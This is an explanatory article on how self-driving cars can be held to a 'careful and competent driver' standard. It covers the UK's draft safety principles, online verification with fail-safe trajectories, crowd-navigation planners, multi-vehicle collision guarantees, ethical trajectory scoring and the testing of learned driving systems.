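Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Careful and competent driving is already the legal benchmark for humans, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

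The UK government published draft safety principles in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" such drivers, which the government considers higher than the standard of the average driver. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles are still a draft, and Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary documents, reports that the government expects the full framework by late 2027.

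The draft has ten principles but no reference driver, formula or list of scenarios. For example, vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards "proactively", and interact safely with all road users. They should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, so fewer crashes between cars could not make up for more injuries to cyclists.

The ministry considered setting a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. British fleets will be too small at first to produce statistically significant results, human crash rates vary between roads, and the government has to authorise a vehicle before its crash rate is known. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the test for authorisation, but without a numerical target, the meaning of "careful and competent" is left to judgement.

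Britain's principles therefore replace detailed rules with general ones. The safety case comes mainly from the UN regulation, which the ministry expects to use to approve vehicles. Vehicles then go through a separate authorisation process, guided by the principles, to determine whether they can drive safely and legally on British roads.

To make the standard testable, British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess people. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, which would define a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner. An examiner can judge ordinary driving well, including how a car behaves around cyclists or approaches a school, but will seldom see a sharp cut-in with a truck close behind. Evidence about that still has to come from simulations and test tracks.

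## Computed escape paths and learned driving in place of a complete rule set

Engineers have tried two alternatives to listing scenarios in advance. In one, the car checks as it drives whether it would still have an escape path whatever other road users lawfully do. In the other, the car learns from recorded driving, so nobody has to write an instruction for each situation.

### Checking every plan during the drive

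*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety layer between a car's planner and its controls. The method is called online verification because the car checks each plan while it is driving. It relies on fail-safe trajectories, paths to a safe state that the car computes in advance in case the intended plan becomes unsafe.

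The layer repeats these steps:

1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory, typically several seconds long.
2. The layer computes every position that each other road user could lawfully reach in the next few seconds.
3. It checks that the first part of the intended trajectory (0.6 seconds in the tests) stays clear of all those positions.
4. From the end of that part, it looks for a fail-safe trajectory that also stays clear of them. This must end with the car at a standstill where it may stop, for example in the rightmost lane well away from a junction.
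5. If the plan passes and a fail-safe trajectory exists, the car starts on the new plan. Otherwise it carries on with the last plan that passed, including the fail-safe trajectory at its end.

If a plan fails the check, the car starts following its fail-safe trajectory and returns to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes.

### What other people could lawfully do

The second step does most of the work. Koschi, Pek and colleagues explain how it works for pedestrians. Their model treats a pedestrian as a point that can accelerate by at most 0.6 m/s² in any direction and, by default, moves no faster than 2 m/s. After t seconds, the pedestrian can be at most

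½ × 0.6 × t²

metres from where walking straight on would have led. That is 0.3 metres after one second, 1.2 metres after two and 2.7 metres after three. The layer adds room for the person's body and for measurement errors.

The layer then removes any movement that traffic law forbids. Vehicles may not reverse, leave the road, exceed the speed limit by more than a set margin, or follow the automated car too closely. Pedestrians may not enter the road away from a crossing, with some exceptions. If someone breaks one of these rules, the layer stops applying that rule to them. For example, once a pedestrian steps off the kerb too fast to stop at the edge, the layer allows for the pedestrian crossing the whole road.

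The safety layer starts with everything other road users could physically do, and each traffic rule only removes some of those possibilities. A missing rule therefore makes the car more cautious than necessary but leaves the guarantee intact, whereas in an ordinary rule set it may leave the car with no instruction. A badly translated rule is more dangerous than a missing one, because it could remove something people may lawfully do.

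The physical limits also have to be right. Koschi and colleagues compared their predictions with the movements of 11 pedestrians tracked from a moving car and 389 on a street in Zurich, and every recorded position was inside the predicted region. But the assumed maximum speed of 2 m/s suits people who walk, and a running child is faster. The layer raises the maximum when it measures a higher speed, but by then the car has less room to stop.

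It also has no region for a child it has not detected, such as the girl behind the SUV in Santa Monica. Pek and colleagues mention that a designer could require fail-safe trajectories to end before the edge of what the car can see. This requirement would have made the Waymo approach more slowly.

### The proof and what it assumes

Pek and colleagues prove a property they call legal safety, which means that the car never collides as long as everyone else behaves lawfully. The proof is by induction, as in Mobileye's model. The car starts in a safe place and moves off only with a plan that ends in another safe place. It replaces that plan only with one that also ends in a safe place, so it always has a safe plan to finish, however many new plans fail their checks.

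The proof rests on these assumptions:

- Other road users obey the traffic rules in the prediction and stay within its physical limits.
- The sensors detect everyone who matters, and measurement errors stay within known bounds.
- The car follows its planned path closely enough. Pek and colleagues refer to a separate method for control errors and for the moments between the computed time steps.
- A car standing still in a permitted place is safe.

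They argue that this is stronger than Mobileye's guarantee because it covers every lawful action, not just the expected "proper response". This helps when an oncoming car may either turn or go straight. It makes less difference for the truck behind. The law requires the truck driver to keep a safe distance, so the predicted region for the truck ends just behind the car. If the truck driver is looking at a phone, the guarantee no longer applies. The layer can detect that the truck is too close and search for a new fail-safe trajectory, but one may not exist, as with the boxed-in car on the highway.

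Conflicting traffic laws can also undermine the check. Suppose four cars reach a crossroads together and their designers have added the right-hand rule to the prediction. By law, each of the other three cars must wait, so the predicted regions leave the junction empty. Every car's plan to cross passes the check, and all four set off. They would probably notice one another and stop, but the rule would have caused a near miss, whereas cars that obeyed it would have been deadlocked. To prevent this, the designers would have to add the car's own duty to yield to the check.

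### Tests on recorded and real roads

Pek and colleagues recorded three scenes in real traffic with a BMW 7 Series and ran the safety layer on the recordings afterwards.

In the first case, the car was going to turn left across the paths of oncoming vehicles and a cyclist. For about three seconds no plan passed, because the car might have had to stop in the path of an oncoming vehicle to wait for the cyclist. It followed its fail-safe trajectory and slowed to a stop before the junction. Once the cyclist had gone by, a new plan passed and the car turned ahead of the oncoming traffic.

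In the second case, a pedestrian looking at a phone walked into the road. The car slowed in time, but only because, for this pedestrian, the researchers had relaxed the rule that pedestrians stay on the pavement. In ordinary use, a person or a program would have to decide which pedestrians look inattentive.

The third was a lane change in front of a faster vehicle. The car could begin changing lanes because it had a fail-safe trajectory back to its own lane, which it never needed.

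The researchers repeated the first two scenes with other planners, including one that ignored all other road users, and the layer still prevented every collision. With the planner that ignored others, the car braked at up to 6 m/s² at the junction and stood still for less than two seconds. In the pedestrian scene, its average speed was slightly higher than with the careful planner. This is good evidence that the layer's check does not depend on the quality of the planner, but weaker evidence about real traffic, because people in a recording cannot respond to what the car does.

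The computations took 177 milliseconds on average, well within the 0.6 seconds between plans. No human driver could work out, several times a second, an escape that is safe whatever lawful moves nearby road users make.

In a companion paper, *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff report testing a faster version on the road in 127 drives with a BMW, using foam dummies and simulated vehicles as obstacles. One planner was designed to choose random speeds and weave from side to side. The car avoided every collision by braking or swerving, and the prediction and the fail-safe planner together took about 36 milliseconds.

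Another test measured how often the layer would interfere in busy traffic. A person drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times, and the layer later checked the recorded driving. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed.

| Reason for the failure | Checks | Was the car in fact safe? |
|---|---|---|
| The driver was too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | No |
| Measurements were too uncertain | 18 | Not certain |
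| A pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | No |
| The prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Yes |
| The program missed an existing fail-safe trajectory | 14 | Yes |
| A vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | Yes |

The 54 needless failures amount to roughly 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive, and the longest would have slowed the car by about 30%. This is a small disruption, but the driver had priority on most of the route. The missing right-of-way rules would matter more on streets with more unmarked junctions.

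### Regions that fill the road

The predicted regions grow quickly with time, and a faster car takes longer to stop, so the layer has to leave more room at higher speeds. The last column shows how far a pedestrian could stray from a straight path before the car stops, if the car follows its plan for 0.6 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². These distances are based on the 0.6 m/s² limit, before the layer applies any traffic rules.

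| Speed | Time until the car has stopped | Distance covered | Pedestrian could stray by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | 1.1 s | 2.6 m | 0.4 m |
| 8 m/s | 1.9 s | 10.1 m | 1.1 m |
| 14 m/s | 2.9 s | 24.7 m | 2.6 m |

At 14 m/s, the region around one pedestrian is wider than a typical lane. If several people are walking in the road, as they might after a football match, their regions merge and no plan at that speed can pass. The car has to slow down, or stop if the crowd is dense enough.

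Robots that move among pedestrians have the same difficulty, which Trautman and Krause (2010) called the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary evasive moves. If each person nearby independently has a 10% chance of blocking a given path, the path has a 59% chance of being clear among five people, 12% among 20 and about 1.5% among 40.

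*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that predicting each person's path more accurately is not enough to get a robot through a crowd. If a group walks towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, even a perfect forecast of where each person would walk if the robot weren't there leaves no gap. The robot has to go all the way round, although the people would have let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot trying to keep out of everyone's way hit a wall.

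### Counting on people to make room

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the robot and the people together. People in a crowd make small adjustments for one another, so a gap may open because someone is walking towards it. Their model scores each combination of paths by

ψ × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …

Each p measures how natural a path is for that person or for the robot. The factor ψ is close to 1 if everyone keeps apart and falls towards zero if any two paths come too close. The robot finds the combination of paths with the highest score, takes the next step on its own path, and repeats the calculation.

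For example, using invented numbers, two people are approaching side by side, and walking straight on scores 1 for each of them. If the robot also goes straight on, ψ is 0.01 and the product is 0.01. If both people move 20 centimetres apart, each of their paths scores 0.8 and ψ is about 1, so the product is about 0.64. A long detour by the robot scores 0.2. The robot therefore heads between the two people before they have moved apart.

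Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested an extended version in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, where a robot had to travel six metres through the crowd in each of 488 runs. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the extended version, which did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. This held at densities of nearly one person per square metre.

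The method relies on people making room for the robot. Trautman and colleagues concede that it assumes the prediction of human behaviour is correct and that "presumably, this is untrue." People also have to notice the robot before they can make room for it. The first robot was almost invisible to diners in a dense crowd, so the team gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

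Simulations can hide this weakness. In *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, Trautman and Patel (2020) report that two cooperative methods that had caused no collisions in simulation were unsafe in 17% of runs on recordings of real crowds. They attribute this to simulated pedestrians who gave way too readily. Tests on recordings may instead overstate the danger, because the recorded people could not step aside for the robot.

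A mistake also matters much more in a car than in a small indoor robot. The car could use the cooperative forecast to choose its intended trajectory, as Google's early cars did when they edged into a four-way stop. It could still require a fail-safe trajectory that assumes no cooperation. At walking pace, the car needs less than a metre to brake, so it could often creep forward. It would still freeze if people stood too close for it to creep forward safely.

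### Guarantees for many vehicles

Vehicles can rely on one another more safely when they all run suitable software. In *R3R*, Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) prove that any number of vehicles can avoid collisions for all future time, even if each communicates only with those nearby. Each vehicle commits to and broadcasts a trajectory that ends in a permanently safe state. Any new trajectory must avoid those that its neighbours have already committed to.

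The proof depends on how far a vehicle may plan. Let R be the greatest distance that a committed trajectory may take a vehicle from where it made the plan, and let δ be the distance that vehicles must keep from each other. If two trajectories come too close, their starting points must be less than 2R + δ apart. The vehicle that planned first may have moved by up to R since then. A radio range of

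3R + δ

is therefore enough for the second vehicle to know about every plan that could conflict with its own.

With a range of 200 metres and δ = 5 metres, R is 65 metres. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s, so it could not make a valid plan at that speed. Either the radio would need a longer range or the car would have to drive more slowly.

Vielmetti and colleagues simulated up to 128 vehicles, assuming that messages arrive instantly and can contain any amount of data. If messages were delayed, two vehicles might commit to the same piece of road before either received the other's message.

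Studt and Schildbach (2026), in *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance*, present a method that needs no messages between vehicles. Each vehicle has a circular area in which it can always come to a safe stop, and no two areas overlap. A fixed rule determines whether a vehicle may move its area. Because every vehicle knows the rule and can measure the others' positions and speeds, each can work out all the areas itself.

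The proof requires every vehicle to follow the same rules, measure all the others and move exactly as its model predicts. It rules out collisions, but a vehicle may still end up stuck at a safe stopping point short of its destination. Neither guarantee covers a pedestrian or a human driver who does not follow the method.

### When every path leads to a collision

A car is in an inevitable collision state if every trajectory it can follow ends in a collision. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 6.25 metres to stop. If a barrier falls across the whole road five metres ahead, the car is in such a state before it hits anything.

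According to Pek and Althoff, identifying these states in arbitrary traffic takes so much computation that most researchers consider only one predicted path for each of the other road users. It is easier to compute how long the car can wait before it has no escape left. Koschi and colleagues did this for a T-junction with three other vehicles. Their program proved that no escape remained after 0.5 seconds and found one the car could begin as late as 0.3 seconds.

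An attentive human with a response time of 0.63 seconds would have been too late, so a computer's speed could change the outcome. But the calculation allowed for sudden turns and full acceleration by the other vehicles, and most drivers would have done neither. The program also ran faster as the situation became more critical, because it had fewer escape paths left to examine.

Online verification keeps the car out of inevitable collision states only while other road users obey the law. If one of them breaks it and the layer finds no new fail-safe trajectory, the car continues on its previous one, even if that now leads to a collision. The method cannot choose the least harmful crash.

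In *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2023), Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp proposed an algorithm that scores trajectories by expected harm, as Goodall's formula does, but calculates this risk separately for each person. It then combines five principles: keep the total risk low, give priority to whoever is worst off, treat people equally, take account of who created the danger, and set a maximum acceptable risk.

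These principles can disagree. Suppose one trajectory gives a cyclist a risk of 0.05 and the car's passenger none, and another gives each of them 0.03. The first has the lower total risk (0.05 against 0.06), but the second is better for the person at greatest risk. If the planner minimizes the total plus w times the highest individual risk, where w is a weight that somebody has to choose, it selects the first trajectory when w is below 0.5 and the second when w is above it.

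Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, where it put people outside the car at less risk than a planner that protected only the occupants did. This shows that the weights have the intended effect, but a simulation cannot establish that the public would accept them. The estimates of probability and harm would also be least reliable when the choice matters most, in an unfamiliar situation with little time left.

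### Drivers trained on data

A learned driving system avoids much of this explicit calculation. Its neural network turns sensor data into a trajectory, even in situations nobody foresaw. In that narrow sense it is complete and consistent from the start, like a rule set that ends with "otherwise, brake". Unlike that default, the network can draw on millions of examples of how people edge into a junction, make room for a cyclist or pass through a crowd.

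Developers differ in how much written code they keep alongside the network. Version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software reached customers in 2024. According to its release notes, one end-to-end network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets. Waymo keeps the separate verification layer described earlier.

Nvidia runs a learned driver and a conventional one side by side. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in January 2026 that an evaluator lets the learned model drive when it is confident that the model can do so safely, and otherwise falls back on the conventional system. The British company Wayve supplies a learned driver to carmakers. Nissan announced in 2025 that it would combine Wayve's software with its own lidar-based perception. The lidar gives the car a second source of evidence about obstacles but does not itself provide a rule for what to do.

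Nvidia's arrangement resembles the fallback controllers that Eberhart and colleagues analyse. Their proofs do not depend on how the main planner works, but they need an exact condition for switching to the fallback. If the evaluator is a learned estimate of confidence, engineers have no such condition to reason about.

### How often learned drivers fail

Bench2Drive, a set of tests in the CARLA simulator, focuses on interactions with other road users. It has 220 short routes covering 44 kinds of scenario, such as cut-ins and pedestrians stepping out. A run succeeds only if the car reaches its destination in time without a traffic violation or collision. UniAD, an end-to-end system from 2023, succeeded on about 16% of the routes, and SimLingo, published in 2025, succeeded on about 67%.

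This is rapid progress, and newer systems probably do better. But a driver that fails on one difficult route in three is not ready to drive without another system checking it. The routes pack difficult encounters close together, and research systems train on far less data than a large fleet collects, so this failure rate can't be used to estimate how often a commercial car fails. Some of the failures were also only late arrivals. Waymo's low crash rates show that a system with many learned parts can do very well on real roads, but not how much of that is due to the learned driver and how much to the layer that checks it.

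Finding the cause of a failure is harder in a learned driver. After the school-bus violations, Waymo could describe the defect as one priority placed above another and reverse their order. If a network trained only on examples illegally passes a school bus, engineers have no line to correct. The developer can retrain it with more examples, but that may change its behaviour in other situations, so the developer must also repeat the other tests.

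### What a written check has to contain

A safety layer makes this less serious because it checks the trajectory rather than the network. In Pek and colleagues' tests, even a planner that ignored all other traffic caused no collisions. A developer could therefore retrain the network any number of times without changing the check.

However, the check covers only the requirements its designers put into it. Pek and colleagues require a fail-safe trajectory to avoid collisions, obey the speed limit, stay on the road and end in a safe place. Suppose a learned driver proposes to pass a school bus while its lights are flashing and no child is near the car's path. If the layer predicts that the children will stay off the road, it accepts the plan, because the plan leads to no collision and the car can still stop. To make the car wait, somebody has to add the rule about school buses, decide what counts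 as an active signal, and decide which rule takes priority when an ambulance is behind the car.
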